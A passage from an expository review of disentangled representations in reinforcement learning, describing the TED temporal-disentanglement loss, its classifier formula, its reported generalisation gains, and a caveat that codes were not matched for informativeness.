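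Other researchers have reported that disentangling does help. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, added a loss called TED to several model-free algorithms. A classifier receives the codes $z$ and $z'$ of two images and has to decide whether they are consecutive frames. Its score is

$$y = \sum_i \Bigl[\,|k_1^i z^i + k_2^i z'^i + b^i| - (\bar k^i z^i + \bar b^i)^2\Bigr] + c,$$

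where $i$ runs over the numbers in the code and the other symbols are learned. Each term uses only one number from each code. If the true factors change independently of one another, the best score is also a sum with one term per factor, so the classifier does best when each number carries one factor. Some of the false pairs come from different episodes, which trains the code to record things that stay fixed within an episode, such as colours. Others come from distant moments of the same episode, which trains it to record things that move.

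Dunion and colleagues trained agents with and without TED on robot-control tasks and simple video games, and let them keep learning after each change to the environment. The agents trained with TED generalised better to unseen background colours and goal positions and recovered faster. Their codes also scored higher on a disentanglement measure.

These results are compatible with those of Träuble and colleagues, because the loss changes more than how the code is arranged. It also trains the encoder to keep whatever distinguishes one moment from the next, including object positions, and a more informative code would help even without separation. Dunion and colleagues compared agents with and without the loss but didn't match them on how informative their codes were, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separation.
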